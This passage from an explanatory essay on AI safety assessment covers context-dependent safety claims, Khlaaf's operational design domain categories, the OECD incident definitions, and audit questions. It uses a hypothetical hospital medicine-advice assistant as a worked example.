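Dobbe concludes that models can't be safe in isolation and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He thinks simpler models or other solutions may be better for many critical uses. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise the general tests in frontier frameworks, but Dobbe goes further and doubts that general-purpose systems suit these uses at all.

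Yu and colleagues reply to an earlier version of Dobbe's argument, which was about calculating the probability of failures. They point out that nuclear plants and aircraft are also complex systems run by people. Engineers in those fields know their estimates are incomplete but still use them to find the largest risks and to set conservative lower bounds. On this view, a benchmark's failure rate is a lower bound on the risk in real use.

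The reply is right about engineering practice, but the claim about a lower bound is too strong. If a benchmark consists entirely of clever attacks, a model may fail 5% of the time in the test and almost never on a ward. When Yu and colleagues adjust for real use, their own figures fall far below the raw failure rates.

A more modest reply is that tests can rule a system out, provided they resemble real use and its other parts can't catch enough of the errors. Dobbe similarly says that unsafe outputs can be a reason to reconsider using a model.

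Suppose the assistant makes critical errors in 30 of 1,500 realistic test questions, or 2%. If the hospital's maximum-dose check catches 95% of them, critical errors remain in 10 of every 10,000 answers, which is ten times the hospital's limit. The true error rate could be lower than 2%, but even at the bottom of the 95% confidence range (about 1.35%), nearly 7 in 10,000 would remain, so the hospital can reject this design without a trial on the wards.

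The same number of tests without a failure wouldn't be enough to accept the assistant, as the earlier calculation showed. The hospital could also make the rejected design acceptable by adding a second nurse's check, if it could show that the check catches at least nine in ten of the remaining errors. It would then have evidence about the whole system, as Dobbe recommends.

### Tying a claim to a context of use

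Heidy Khlaaf's 2023 paper *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* proposes a way to include a system's surroundings in a safety claim. She adapts an idea from self-driving cars, the "operational design domain", which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly, such as motorways in clear weather. Her version for other AI systems has five categories.

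| Category | What it covers | Possible entry for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Advice about medicines on adult wards |
| Users and agents | People who use or oversee the system, and those it affects | Nurses, doctors and patients |
| Vector | The part of the system where a hazard can arise | The patient record, the medicines guide or the screen |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability, race and language | Pregnancy, or a patient who speaks no English |
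| Assets | What the organisation has to protect | Patient records and staff |

Assessors work through combinations of these categories to look for hazards. They rate each hazard for severity and frequency, add safeguards, and then rate it again. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the training data for a skin cancer classifier underrepresent some groups of patients. The trigger is a patient who isn't white, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. She rates this hazard 2B (critical and probable).

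Khlaaf requires a separate assessment for each intended use. If the hospital's supplier says the assistant is "safe for healthcare", the hospital should ask whether the assessment covered adult wards. It would need another assessment before using the assistant for children.

She also separates what a system should achieve from what it must not do to others. For example, a self-driving car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner too sharply. A car could pass every test of the first requirement while forcing other drivers to brake hard. Similarly, a test of whether the assistant follows its instructions doesn't show that the instructions lead to safe doses.

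Khlaaf's method doesn't explain how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard. She leaves that to future research, so two assessors could fill in the same table and give different ratings. The table shows what a claim covers, but the hospital still needs tests to support the ratings.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. The report came out of a meeting of more than 45 experts and practitioners that Columbia University and Mozilla organised in San Francisco in November 2024. It criticises definitions of safety as either accident prevention or alignment with human values, because neither captures the broader meaning used in fields such as healthcare and energy. The writers prefer "the absence of harm to people or the environment" from a system's outcomes, which they think nobody can establish without considering an intended use.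 Khlaaf is one of the writers and the report cites her paper, so it isn't independent support for her argument.

In the Columbia report, François and colleagues object that discussions of AI safety concentrate on direct users and neglect other people whose lives a system affects. They compare this with car safety, where a standard might protect only the driver, or also passengers, pedestrians and, some would say, people who breathe the exhaust. A large car may appeal to its buyer but endanger other road users. At the hospital, a test in which nurses rate the assistant's answers would cover its users but not the patients, who would receive any wrong dose.

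### Comparing the scope with recorded incidents

An organisation can also check its definition against things that have already gone wrong elsewhere. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, provide definitions for this purpose in a paper for the OECD. An AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

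- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A wrong dose that makes a patient ill is an incident, and one that a nurse notices in time is a hazard. Guide 51 instead defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. The hospital already uses the Guide 51 meaning in its hazard table, so it should keep the term "near miss" in its log.

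The OECD definitions are broader than the hospital's because they include deliberate misuse, psychological harm, financial loss and damage to reputation. This makes them useful for finding gaps. If the OECD counts an event and the hospital doesn't, somebody at the hospital should be able to name the policy that covers it.

They are draft definitions that leave each country free to choose its own scope. An article by the Digital Safety Research Institute, two of whose researchers helped draft the paper, calls it a "recommendation". That could mislead a lawyer, because the OECD uses this word for formal instruments that its members adopt.

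The OECD applies the definitions in a public database. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AI models analyse about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and classify each as an incident, a hazard or neither. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health.

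The hospital could take 50 health events from the database and apply its scope statement to each. If 28 fall within its definition of safety, 17 belong to another policy and five belong to none, the discussion could focus on those five. The hospital shouldn't use the database to estimate how often something happens because, as the OECD acknowledges, it contains only a subset of events, and errors such as a wrong dose on a ward rarely make the news.

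To check its own log, the hospital can look for events that staff failed to report. Suppose the assistant has 60,000 conversations about symptoms in a year, and the log has no cases of late treatment. A doctor reads 500 of these conversations at random and finds two in which the assistant wrongly told a nurse that an urgent symptom could wait. That suggests about 240 such answers in the year. With only two cases the estimate is very uncertain, but even the low end of the 95% range is about 30. The empty log would then mean that staff aren't recognising or reporting the problem.

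The hospital can choose criteria for its reporting form from the 29 in the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). It should add a box for each harm in its own scope statement, including late treatment.

### Audit questions

An auditor should ask for a document or a test result in answer to each of these questions:

1. Which harm in the definition does each test measure, and which harms have no test?
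2. Did the testers examine the model alone or the complete product, and which version?
3. What counts as a failure, and do minor and fatal errors count equally?
4. How do the test questions differ from the ones real users ask?
5. Which users, languages and conditions does the safety claim cover?
6. What is the highest failure rate that the results can't rule out, and is it below the tolerable level?
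7. Which people could the system harm without their ever using it, and how did the testers include them?
8. Which harms in the definition never appear in the incident log, and has anyone looked for them?
9. What has changed in the product or the way people use it since the last test?
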